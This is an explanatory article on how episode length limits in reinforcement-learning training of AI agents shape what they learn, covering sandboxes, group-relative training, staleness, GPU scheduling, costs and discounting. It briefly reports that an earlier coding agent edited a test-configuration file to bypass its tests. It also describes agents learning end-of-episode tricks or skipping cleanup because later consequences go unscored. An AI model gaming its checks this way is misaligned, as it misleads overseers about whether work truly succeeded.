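# Episode length limits in agent training and the obstacles that appear only in long runs

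## What a training episode is and which obstacles need time

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads a request, runs commands or edits files, reads the results, and continues until it stops or is stopped. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make behaviour like that in the better attempts more likely. An episode is one attempt, from its starting state to the point where it ends and is scored. Episodes usually last minutes or hours. After each one, the training system discards the agent's environment and starts again from a clean copy.

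Agents in everyday use often don't get a clean copy of their environment for each task. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, which work through task after task while conversation history, files and memory accumulate. Such a run, called a persistent session, can last days or weeks, long enough for an early mistake to spread, a fact to go out of date, a disk to fill up or an outside service to change. Whether short episodes prepare an agent for these difficulties depends on what the episodes leave out.

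### One coding task from start to finish

Amazon's training system is a typical case. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sandman* that it created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents. A sandbox is a computing environment where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside it. Each task consists of an issue (a written bug report), a repository (the program's source code) at a particular version, an image (a frozen copy of the operating system and software the code needs) and a set of tests.

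Suppose the issue reports that an invoicing program rounds totals wrongly. The system creates a sandbox from the image and passes the issue to the model as text. The model writes a command that searches the code for the rounding function, gets the search results back, opens a file, changes a line and runs the program to see whether the totals now come out right. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built for the company's code editor, puts this formally. Given a prompt $x$, the agent takes actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ and receives responses $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. Let $h_i$ stand for all the actions and responses before step $i$. A model with weights $\theta$ then draws its next action from the distribution

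$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, h_i).$$

The agent's policy conditions each action only on information from the current episode. That includes work from an earlier episode only if someone puts it in the prompt or leaves it in the sandbox for the agent to find. A rollout is the complete record of what the model saw, wrote and did during the episode.

When the agent stops, Amazon's system extracts the patch (the difference between the edited and original code), applies it in a separate sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. It leaves out changes to test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a coding set-up in which the reward arrives only at the end of the episode and is 1 if the test suite passes and 0 otherwise. Cursor also rewards code that is succinct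 and follows good engineering practice.

The score then has to become a change in the weights. Amazon uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of group-relative training, in which the system makes several attempts at the same task and compares each with the rest. In its simplest form, an attempt with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ attempts gets the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

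If three of eight attempts at the rounding bug pass, the group mean is 0.375. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375, so the update makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Cursor dropped that step because it magnified small differences in behaviour within groups where every attempt was equally correct.

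Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, usually trains a second model alongside the agent. This value model, or critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from any intermediate state, which gives the algorithm a baseline for each step. Group-relative training avoids the need to train a critic, but it assigns a single advantage to the whole rollout. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that this does not separate a useful decision about where to look for the bug from a later edit that breaks the patch.

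Amazon's system then resets by releasing both sandboxes and starting the next episode from an untouched image. Yan and colleagues note that the usual commands for undoing changes to a repository, "git reset" and "git clean", do not restore the whole environment, so before reusing a grading sandbox they also check installed packages, system and home directories, environment settings, the time zone and running processes. Work can leave traces in any of these places if the machine is not reset.

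*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt that ends in success, failure or time-out. A time-out occurs when the episode reaches its time limit, which developers may set in hours, steps or tokens. If the task could still continue at that point, ending the episode is called truncation. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026) treats the limit as a design decision that affects learning, because agents can develop different skills with a cap of 5 turns than with a cap of 600.

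### Harness, context window and compaction

The model only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that executes its commands, keeps its files and determines what text it receives next. Cursor trains its model in the same harness that its customers use, so that training resembles deployment. The choice of harness can affect performance considerably. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 simulated days. When they moved two of their strongest models from a minimal harness to Claude Code and Codex, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse.

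The harness has to fit the history into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. Froger and colleagues used a window of 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in their main experiments. A long run eventually outgrows any such window, and the harness then has to shorten the history. One method, compaction, replaces older history with a summary, but Cursor acknowledges that the model can lose critical information this way. Some harnesses delete old text without summarizing it. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online business, and its harness starts removing the oldest exchanges once the transcript passes 120,000 tokens, aiming to free 60,000. The agent can protect information from deletion only by saving it in a separate store of up to 20 notes.

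### Five measures of length

A run can be long by one measure and short by another. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models operate a simulated vending machine, and it reports figures that can be used to compare five measures of length.

| Measure | What it counts | Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Messages, turns or actions | Up to 2,000 messages |
| Tokens | Text the model processes | About 25 million in most runs |
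| Run time | Hours on a real clock | 5 to 10 hours in most runs |
| Simulated time | Days inside the simulated world | Up to 222 days |
| Human time | Working time a person would need | One person played for 5 hours |

More than seven months of business could thus fit into a working day. The human figure of five hours is the length of the session, and the player had reached only about day 67 by the end of it. Those days were simulated, so the person's working time also differs from the calendar time of the business.

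Designers choose how simulated time passes. In *Vending-Bench*, each tool use advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can skip to the next morning. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, every business command takes 30 minutes of simulated time, while reading or writing notes takes none. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides when to advance time and can take any number of actions before issuing the command to do so. A simulated year takes a few hundred turns.

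Even when the environment and rules are the same, the number of turns, the amount of text and the running time do not increase in proportion to one another. In E-Commerce Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the simulated year in 432 turns, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. Kimi K2.6 took 1,017 turns, more than twice as many as Opus 4.7, but added only 431 tokens per turn compared with 1,058, so the two models processed about the same amount of text. In Amazon's coding runs, waiting for the model's next action took up 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's running time, so faster hardware for the model would shorten the runs without reducing the number of steps.

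For these reasons, a reader who knows only that an agent "ran for a year" can infer little about the length of its episode. Human working time has become the most common measure for comparing models, chiefly through the evaluation group METR's time-horizon measurements, but it is a better measure of how difficult a task is than of how long a run lasts.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

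The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes three properties that the research literature often conflates. A task has a long horizon if it requires many successive decisions or actions. A model has a long context if it can attend to many tokens at once. The system as a whole has long-term memory if information available at one step or session remains available at a later one, whether in the context, in a file or in the weights.

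A long task, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the others. CEO-Bench has a very long task but a short context, because its harness clears the action history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the system prompt and a memory file that the agent edits. YC-Bench keeps the last 20 turns and a notepad. In the coding experiments in *No Reset*, the context grew long although no single task was long. The agents resolved up to 40 separate issues in one session, and with a larger window the accumulated history reached 900,000 tokens. Even a model with a huge window has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that stores a user's preferences does have long-term memory, even if it never does a long task.

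The number of steps a task takes can depend on the agent, although the survey's definition of horizon treats it as a property of the task alone. One model took six times as many turns as another over the same simulated year. It makes sense to name the unit whenever a horizon is given, and to say whether the number is what the task requires or what a particular agent used.

### Four obstacles in a three-week job

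Suppose a company of a dozen people rents out camera equipment. It has a booking website, an invoicing program, a customer database and a nightly backup. An agent gets access to the server, a computing budget, and instructions to keep everything working for three weeks by fixing bugs, installing updates and handling staff requests. The agent works in one persistent session.

State drift is a growing gap between the actual state of the work and the state it should be in, or the state the agent believes it is in. For example, on day 2 an agent fixes a rounding bug in the invoice code but misses a second copy of the same function in the refund code. It records the bug as fixed in its notes. On day 5 it builds a discount feature on top of the refund code, and by day 12 hundreds of refunds don't match their invoices.

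A stale assumption is a belief that was true or harmless when the agent formed it but no longer is when the agent acts on it. For example, on day 3 the agent writes a script that exports the first 500 customers for a newsletter. The company has 430 customers, so the script includes them all. By day 16 the company has 510, and the script omits ten of them without an error message. Froger and colleagues observed a similar problem in their experiments with simulated personal assistants. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the script was reused in later tasks with the same limit. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs using scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so some of the gap may come from weaker runs also producing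 weaker scripts.

Resource exhaustion means running out of something the work uses up, such as money, storage or tokens. For example, suppose an agent leaves behind a two-gigabyte copy of the database each time it tests a change. At four tests a day, the copies fill 80 gigabytes of free disk space in ten days, and that night's backup fails.

Changing circumstances are events that the agent did not cause. On day 9 the company's payment provider switches off an old version of its interface, and card payments stop working although nobody has changed the website.

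This last obstacle is easy to confuse with a stale assumption, but either can occur without the other. If the agent reads the provider's warning in time and adapts the website, circumstances have changed but no assumption has gone stale. An assumption can also go stale through the agent's own actions, with no outside change. For example, the agent might move a folder on day 6, then on day 14 run an old script that still writes to the previous location.

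### Why an obstacle can be missing from training

For each obstacle, we need to know whether an agent can encounter it during training. If it can't, there are three possible reasons.

The episode may be too short. The backup fails only after ten days of leftover database copies fill the disk, so an episode that ends after two hours never reaches the failure. A high enough time limit would let the agent encounter the full disk.

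Resetting the environment between episodes may remove an obstacle. For example, exporting a mailing list fits easily into one episode, and so does exporting it again two weeks later. The obstacle comes from the script left over from the first job. If every job starts in a fresh sandbox, that script is gone, and giving each job more time doesn't bring it back.

The sandbox may also never have contained the obstacle. The containers in *What Broke & Why* have no network connection, so changes by a payment provider can't reach them. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, packs everything the tests need into the image so that nothing depends on the state of outside servers. An agent could work in such a sandbox for three weeks without the provider's interface changing. Developers have a good reason to freeze the environment, because one that shifts between attempts gives the same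 code different rewards, and group-relative training would update the model on that difference. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known-good patches under different execution conditions, 15 received different verdicts, 11 of them when outgoing network traffic was blocked. Cursor takes a middle course and lets its sandboxes reach the internet through a filtering proxy.

Making a task longer therefore does not by itself make its environment change independently of the agent. *Business Arena* (2026) describes even the long coding benchmarks as worlds that stay fixed while the agent acts. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes benchmarks that add more work on the way to a goal from those that run for a set number of simulated days, during which bills fall due and conditions change even if the agent does nothing. The camera company needs an agent that can cope with the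 second kind of environment.

In a simulation, researchers can vary the length of a run separately from how much the environment changes. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues cut the run from 500 days to 50, and every model they tested still finished below its starting cash. When they instead removed the simulated competitor, in a test with one model, the task became much easier. The shorter run also leaves less time to earn back early spending, so it does not fully isolate the effect of length. Still, the result fits the view that a changing environment can be hard even in a short run.

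The reasons can also combine. The faulty refund code does much damage only after several days of further work in the same repository, so either a short limit or a reset is enough to keep the damage out of training. A trainer can sometimes put an obstacle that takes days to develop into a short episode. For example, a ten-minute episode can begin with a disk that is already 95 percent full. The agent then has to deal with the shortage but gets no practice in avoiding one.

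## How long training episodes run and why they are not longer

The longest training episodes with published durations appear to be Alibaba's, which last a few hours. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how the company trains agents to build entire software repositories from written specifications. An agent building a repository interacts with its environment hundreds of times and processes around a million tokens, compared with tens of interactions to fix one bug in an existing repository. Longer episodes would leave expensive hardware idle and yield less learning per attempt.

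### Published lengths

Alibaba's system makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each task. With Qwen 3.6 122B, a rollout lasted 1.93 hours on average, and the longest of the 16 averaged 2.96 hours. The longest rollout took four hours or more on only 9.51 percent of tasks.

The company's flagship model, Qwen 3.8 2.4T, is about twenty times as large, and its attempts ran longer. Wang and colleagues raised the time limit for it, yet more attempts reached the limit. Among tasks with complete timing records, 61.1 percent took at least four hours, and in 38.2 percent of these the longest attempt ended at the overall time limit. The system discards such attempts because they run out of time before getting a valid score, so the model often learned nothing from the attempts that ran longest. Training updated the weights 48 times in 75.42 hours and raised the model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of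 repository building, from 52.5 to 58.5 percent.

Five other training systems from 2026 have published limits or durations. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) and *ThunderSync* (2026) train agents on command-line tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) and Ant Group's *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cover software engineering. *VSearcher* (2026) trains an agent to search the web using text and images.

| System | Time per episode | Steps per episode |
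|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 122B model | 1.93 hours on average | Hundreds of interactions |
| *VSearcher* | Limit of 2.5 hours | Limit of 30 tool calls |
| *Li²SAO* | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 300 turns |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Limit of 30 minutes | No limit |
| Qu and colleagues | About 8 minutes for the slowest attempt in one group | Limit of 96 turns |
| *ThunderSync* | Limit of 2 minutes per command | Limit of 300 turns |

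A task can be short even if its time limit is generous. VSearcher allows two and a half hours for 30 tool calls because running many attempts in parallel slows each one. Qu and colleagues call their tasks "long-horizon", but the attempts they profiled took minutes.

The systems also treat time-outs differently. OpenThoughts-Agent gives a timed-out attempt a reward of zero. VSearcher includes a timed-out attempt when calculating the advantages of the other attempts in the group but does not train on it. Alibaba's system has a separate limit for the agent's own work, and when an attempt reaches that limit, an evaluator scores what the agent has built so far. *KLong* (2026), a method for tasks that exceed the usual limits, extends the time limit in stages during training.

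Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to have published no episode lengths for their agents. Cursor reports that its agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a long task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and describe the market for training environments as "largely behind closed doors". The leading laboratories may therefore already train on longer episodes than Alibaba does.

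### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Group-relative training can't use a group until every attempt in it has a score. In one group of eight that Qu and colleagues profiled, seven attempts finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470 seconds, so the first seven went unused for more than five minutes.

Each update needs many groups, so it also has to wait for the slowest ones. Qu and colleagues used 64 groups per update. The first 48 were complete after 314 seconds and the last 16 took until 501 seconds, so a quarter of the groups accounted for 37 percent of the waiting time. The number of finished attempts is a poor measure of progress in such a system. Finishing one group at a time would turn 56 attempts into seven complete groups of eight, but if the same attempts are spread evenly over eight groups, every group is one attempt short and there is nothing to train on.

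While the last attempts, or rollouts, finish, most of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run and train the model) are nearly idle. Developers have two standard ways to arrange the hardware. In a shared pool, all GPUs generate rollouts and then all switch to training, so the whole pool waits for the last rollout. With separate pools, some GPUs only generate rollouts while the others only train. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, cites severe idling during long agent rollouts as the reason for using separate pools.

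Separate pools for generation and training create a different kind of idling, because the training GPUs run out of data whenever rollouts take longer than an update. Moving machines from training to generation doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues started with 16 servers in each pool, then moved eight from training to generation, and twelve updates took 7.7 percent longer. Rollouts tended to finish in bursts, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each burst.

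Stragglers delay training more when episodes are longer. An attempt that takes about three times as long as the rest of its group delays training by about five minutes if the others take two and a half minutes, and by about four days if they take two days. A time limit caps this delay.

### Why the system can't simply pause a long run

Alibaba's system can't use the obvious remedy of saving an unfinished run, updating the model, and continuing the run later. It uses unmodified Claude Code as its harness and has access only to the harness's requests to the model and the final evaluation of the work. It has no general way to save the harness mid-task and restart it. If the model stops answering, the harness may stall or time out, and the attempt then fails for a reason unrelated to the agent's decisions. Wang and colleagues could have written their own harness, but they wanted to train the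 model in the software in which customers would use it.

A developer that controls both the harness and the sandboxes has more options. Cursor's platform can copy a sandbox's files and memory during a rollout, and the company uses these copies to recover long coding runs after a failure. *Iris* (2026) describes a web search agent whose training system keeps the completed turns of unfinished sessions so that a few long sessions do not delay an update, but the system has to start about twice as many rollouts as it needs. Saving a run is less useful when the task involves the outside world, because a payment provider, for example, would continue to change its service while the agent's sandbox was frozen.

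### Outdated weights

If the system trains while rollouts are still running, those rollouts come from an older version of the model. This lag, called staleness, matters because the current model is updated using actions it might no longer take. Developers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when it was generated. These ratios become unreliable as the two versions diverge, and Alibaba's system caps them at 5.

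*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), which tested its methods on mathematics problems, reports that learning was slower at first when the system accepted rollouts with a larger lag. It divides the lag into a part that builds up while the model is generating and a part that builds up while the finished rollout waits to be used. Better queueing can reduce only the second part, but in a week-long episode most of the lag would come from generation.

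Li²SAO loads new weights between the agent's steps during a rollout. Later steps then come from a more recent model, but the rollout mixes steps from different versions.

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the average staleness in their system. The system collects rollouts in rounds. Each round feeds $\mu$ updates, and only after the last of these does the system send the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. To keep those machines busy, it can also queue extra tasks in advance. Let $\varphi$ be the number of these extra tasks, divided by the number of tasks that one update uses. The staleness $d$ of a group is the number of updates that separate the weights available when the group entered the queue from the weights that the group is about to change. On average,

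$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \varphi + \frac{\mu - 1}{2}.$$

Suppose there are no extra tasks and each round feeds three updates. The first update uses rollouts from the current weights, so its lag is 0. The second uses rollouts from the same round, but the weights have changed once, so its lag is 1. The third has a lag of 2. The average lag is 1, or $(3-1)/2$.

The proof counts how much age the waiting groups gain and lose. One of Alibaba's configurations has $\mu = 3$, $\varphi = 0.5$ and 32 tasks per update, so the queue starts each round with $3.5 \times 32 = 112$ groups. After the three updates, 80, 48 and 16 groups remain, and each remaining group ages by one update each time, for a total gain of 144 units of age. For the average age in the queue to stay the same from round to round, the 96 groups used in the round must remove 144 units, an average of 1.5 each. The formula gives the same result,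 $0.5 + 1$.

Episode length doesn't appear in the formula. The average lag can be 1.5 updates whether rollouts take two hours or a week, although week-long rollouts take far longer to collect. The formula also measures a group's age from when it entered the queue and doesn't account for which version of the model produced each action.

### Moving GPUs between generating and training

QwenGyre reduces idling by switching GPUs between generating rollouts and training as rollouts finish. Its scheduler divides the hardware into cells, groups of servers that can do either job. The experiments with the smaller model used eight cells, each of which could serve 144 rollouts at once.

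All eight cells begin by generating, with room for 1,152 rollouts in total. The first cell can switch to training once no more than 1,008 rollouts are queued or running, because the other seven can hold that many, and the next can switch at 864. The scheduler also checks that enough complete groups have been available for long enough to keep the cell busy. Before a cell switches, the system redirects its requests to cells still generating. The harness and the agent's files stay where they are, so the agent's run continues. The first cell to switch keeps the official copy of the weights and applies each update, while cells that join later copy those weights and share the training work.

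Switching a cell to training took 8.52 seconds on average, and switching it back took 3.46 seconds. Both times are negligible next to rollouts that last hours. Over 48 updates with the smaller model, QwenGyre was 1.42 to 1.53 times as fast as separate pools and 1.36 to 1.47 times as fast as a shared pool, with similar training scores.

For the flagship model, the figure was 75.42 hours, compared with 134.55 hours for separate pools and 91.47 hours for a shared pool. The gain over the shared pool was smaller than before. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because so many tasks ran nearly to the time limit. When most attempts end at about the same time, few GPUs become free early for the scheduler to reassign.

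Pacemaker gives priority to groups that are almost complete and predicts when GPUs should switch to training. Qu and colleagues report that it was 1.30 times as fast as their own re-implementation of QwenGyre. But the comparison used much shorter tasks and only 64 GPUs. At that scale QwenGyre had a single cell to switch, so it couldn't move hardware gradually. The result therefore doesn't show which system would be faster on rollouts that last for hours.

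### Forty-eight updates with week-long episodes

Better scheduling lets other work continue during a long rollout, but the rollout still takes as long as before. Suppose a developer wants to make 48 updates, the same number as Alibaba, but with episodes that last a week. If each update waits for fresh rollouts from the latest weights, training takes 48 weeks. If each round of rollouts feeds three updates, training takes 16 weeks, with an average staleness of one update. These figures leave out the time that the updates themselves take.

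More updates per round would save more time but would use older data. Taylor and Taylor (2026), two leaders of the company General Reasoning, say in their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. With nine updates per round, the last would have a lag of eight, and 48 updates would take six rounds, or six weeks, whereas Alibaba's run took just over three days. The limit of eight is based on one company's own models, and nobody knows whether it would hold for week-long episodes.

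Adding machines would not shorten a round to less than a week. Each action depends on the result of the previous one, so a developer can't split an attempt into seven parts and run them on the same day. Extra machines shorten a round only if attempts are waiting for a free machine. *WAR* (2026) makes a similar point about current systems, in which a few long rollouts can leave many workers idle near the end of a step, even after developers add more workers. Extra machines could still run more attempts in parallel, which would make each update more reliable and might reduce the number of updates needed.

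Faster chips would shorten runs like Amazon's, which mostly wait for the model, but they wouldn't make a nightly backup happen sooner or a customer reply more quickly.

### Rare success

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. Its chances of completing 100 steps and 1,000 steps are

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

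The agent succeeds 37 percent of the time on the shorter task and 0.004 percent of the time on the longer one, although its reliability per step is the same on both.

This is a serious problem for group-relative training, which gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt receives the same score. The chance that all 16 attempts in a group fail is less than 0.1 percent for the 100-step task, but 99.93 percent at 1,000 steps. At that longer length, a run with 48 updates, 32 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task would average about one success in 24,576 attempts.

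Developers therefore look for tasks the model can already do occasionally. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An agent that is 99 percent reliable per step falls below 2 percent at about 390 steps. To stay at 2 percent over 1,000 steps, it would need to be 99.6 percent reliable per step.

The arithmetic is too pessimistic for agents that notice and fix their mistakes. It also applies only when an attempt either passes or fails. Alibaba's evaluator gives partial credit, so an agent can still learn from a group of unfinished repositories if some score higher than others. For pass-or-fail tasks, *h1* (2025) proves in a simplified model that training directly on long tasks requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

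### Noise and credit

Even when some attempts succeed, it is harder to learn from a long one. For an attempt with advantage $A$ and $T$ actions, the basic form of the update is

$$g = A \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, h_i).$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the weights that would make one action more likely. The attempt's advantage multiplies every term, including those for actions that had no effect on the outcome, and these add noise. If the terms are about the same size and uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $T$. The sum for an attempt with 10,000 actions then has 100 times the variance of the sum for one with 100 actions, and the developer would need 100 times as many attempts to average the noise down to the same level. Dividing by the length of the attempt, as Alibaba's system does, stops long attempts from dominating the update,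 but it shrinks the useful part of the sum along with the noise.

Taylor and Taylor list this growing variance as one of the main difficulties of long tasks, along with credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to the result. One of Alibaba's rollouts shows how hard credit assignment can be. The agent was building a data analysis library with nine packages, and the harness made 636 requests to the model. The agent gave parts of the work to sub-agents, one of which was interrupted before it had finished. A later test run reported 259 tests passed and one skipped, but a separate check found that several packages were missing, and the main agent then started another sub-agent to build them. The decisions to hand out the work, trust the tests and run the separate check differed greatly in quality, but the system assigns the same advantage to every part of the rollout that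 it selects for training, whatever score the library gets.

A value model could help here, because its estimates can show that the agent's position improved after one decision and got worse after another. It could also shorten the wait for week-long episodes, because the system can train on the estimates before an episode ends. Taylor and Taylor recommend value models for both reasons but acknowledge that the developer has to train a second model and that systematic errors in its estimates carry over into the agent's updates.

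### An experiment that varied only the length

Long tasks are usually also more complicated than short ones, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (ICML 2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of length by building tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning at each step, varying only the number of actions needed to finish.

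Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and to exploration, since the agent has more opportunities to go wrong before it reaches a reward.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to reduce the number of decisions in an episode. One gives the agent higher-level actions that each combine several steps. In Sudoku, for example, such an action might fill in several cells at once. The other divides the task into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks, often without further training.

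Some of the instability may come from the training algorithm. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained a small model on Sudoku tasks that required at least 5, 10 or 15 steps. With group-relative training, the agent took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on. With a method that tries out small changes to the model's weights, the agent stayed close to the minimum number of steps.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is good evidence that length alone causes trouble, because the tasks differed only in length. It also gives developers a reason to prefer short episodes, since agents trained on fewer decisions did better on longer tasks. But a longer Sudoku contains more of the same steps, and the puzzle doesn't change while the agent is thinking. Reducing the number of decisions also doesn't necessarily reduce the time an episode takes, since an agent could use a single action to wait for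 tomorrow's backup.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. The environment can cost extra. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put the cost of a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at about $300,000.

Longer tasks also cost more to check. If no attempt succeeds, the developer doesn't know whether the task is too hard for the model or impossible for anyone. One founder's solution was to have another person solve the task independently. If a task takes an expert three weeks of full-time work, at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that check alone would cost $12,000.

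Longer attempts also cost more to run. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computing costs per task. If that covered two-hour attempts and the cost rose in proportion to time, week-long attempts would cost 84 times as much, or about $200,000 per task. A thousand tasks would cost $200 million. That is a large sum for most developers, but only about 1 percent of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain say OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The largest laboratories could probably afford some week-long episodes, but they would still have to wait a week for each round of results.

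## What a time limit keeps out of training

Ending episodes after a few hours keeps training affordable, but it limits what the agent can learn in two ways. Events after the limit don't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the agent for preparing for them. The agent also gets no practice with situations that take longer than the limit to develop.

### Consequences after the end

The classic analysis comes from Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its future rewards. For a run with no fixed end, the return from step $t$ is

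$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where $R_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a time limit at step $T$, the sum stops early:

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T.$$

Any reward or penalty after step $T$ is missing from the second sum.

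Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state world. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, jumping with $n$ steps left earns $1-(n-1) = 2-n$ in total. In a ten-step episode, an immediate jump scores −8 and a jump on the last step scores 1. The best policy is therefore to wait for nine steps and then jump, although the agent would be stuck in B if the world continued.

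A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper earned rewards for moving forward in episodes of 300 steps, and its input included the time left. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued.

Both agents need to know how much time remains, because the trap and the fall do their damage soon afterwards. If damage takes longer than an episode to appear, an agent can learn to be careless without knowing the remaining time. For the camera company's agent, deleting leftover database copies during a two-hour episode would use up a command and earn nothing, because the disk never fills before the reset. If time is tight, attempts that skip the cleanup may finish more often, and training would then favour them.

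Ending an episode as soon as the agent fails can also keep the consequences of failure out of training. Such endings speed up training by removing states in which the outcome is already certain, according to the documentation for the imitation library, which is software for learning from demonstrations and human feedback. But an agent trained this way gets no practice in carrying on after a failure, which it may have to do in a three-week job.

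### Discounting and the effective horizon

The discount factor can make an agent short-sighted even if there is no time limit. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a rough measure of how many steps ahead an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ takes into account. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away then counts for 37 percent of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004 percent.

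Suppose an agent saves 1 point now by skipping a cleanup but loses 100 points 1,000 steps later as a result. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the later penalty counts for 0.004 points, so skipping the cleanup looks worthwhile. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, which gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the same penalty counts for 90 points.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI tested longer horizons on its agent for the video game Dota 2. Each step took 0.133 seconds of game time and the discount factor $\gamma$ was about 0.9993, which gave an effective horizon of 180 seconds. An already skilled agent won more games when its training continued with longer horizons. The gains became smaller but continued up to the longest horizons tested, 6 to 12 minutes. A game could take up to two hours, so even the best of these agents gave little weight to events an hour away.

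Developers of language-model agents often set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes discounting. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents this way on household tasks and simulated science experiments, with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the last turn. The time limit, rather than discounting, then restricts the agent's foresight. If the limit were removed too, the undiscounted sum of rewards over an endless run could grow without bound, so a developer would have to choose a $\gamma$ below 1 that still gives enough weight to distant events. If the camera company's agent took one action a minute, a backup failure ten days away would be 14,400 steps ahead. The failure would count for 24 percent of its value at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and practically nothing at 0.999.

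### Scoring an unfinished run

When an episode reaches its time limit, the developer has to decide what the unfinished attempt is worth. The simplest choice is to count it as a failure. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of mathematical reasoning models, shows what this rewards. For a given problem, the expected score is

$$J = p \times \bar r,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model finishes within the limit and $\bar r$ is its accuracy when it does. Training can raise the score by improving either factor. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the system initially cut off some 40 percent of answers. During the first 100 updates the score rose mainly because more answers fitted within the limit, while accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply.

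When the developers later tested the model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it was about as accurate as before training, and its average answer had shrunk from 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Training with higher limits then increased both length and accuracy. This is good evidence that a tight limit need not do lasting harm in mathematics, where shorter reasoning can lead to the same answer. But an agent that saves time by skipping checks and cleanup may do equally well during the episode and worse afterwards.

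A higher limit can also cause problems. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares models trained with length limits from 4K to 16K. The 4K model tended to stop too early and the 16K model to continue too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 turns, while the 16K model succeeded in three of eight, averaging 23. Eight attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely. In failed runs on another task, building a simple web scraper, the 16K model often had a working script, found a minor formatting problem, and then either kept correcting it or broke the solution.

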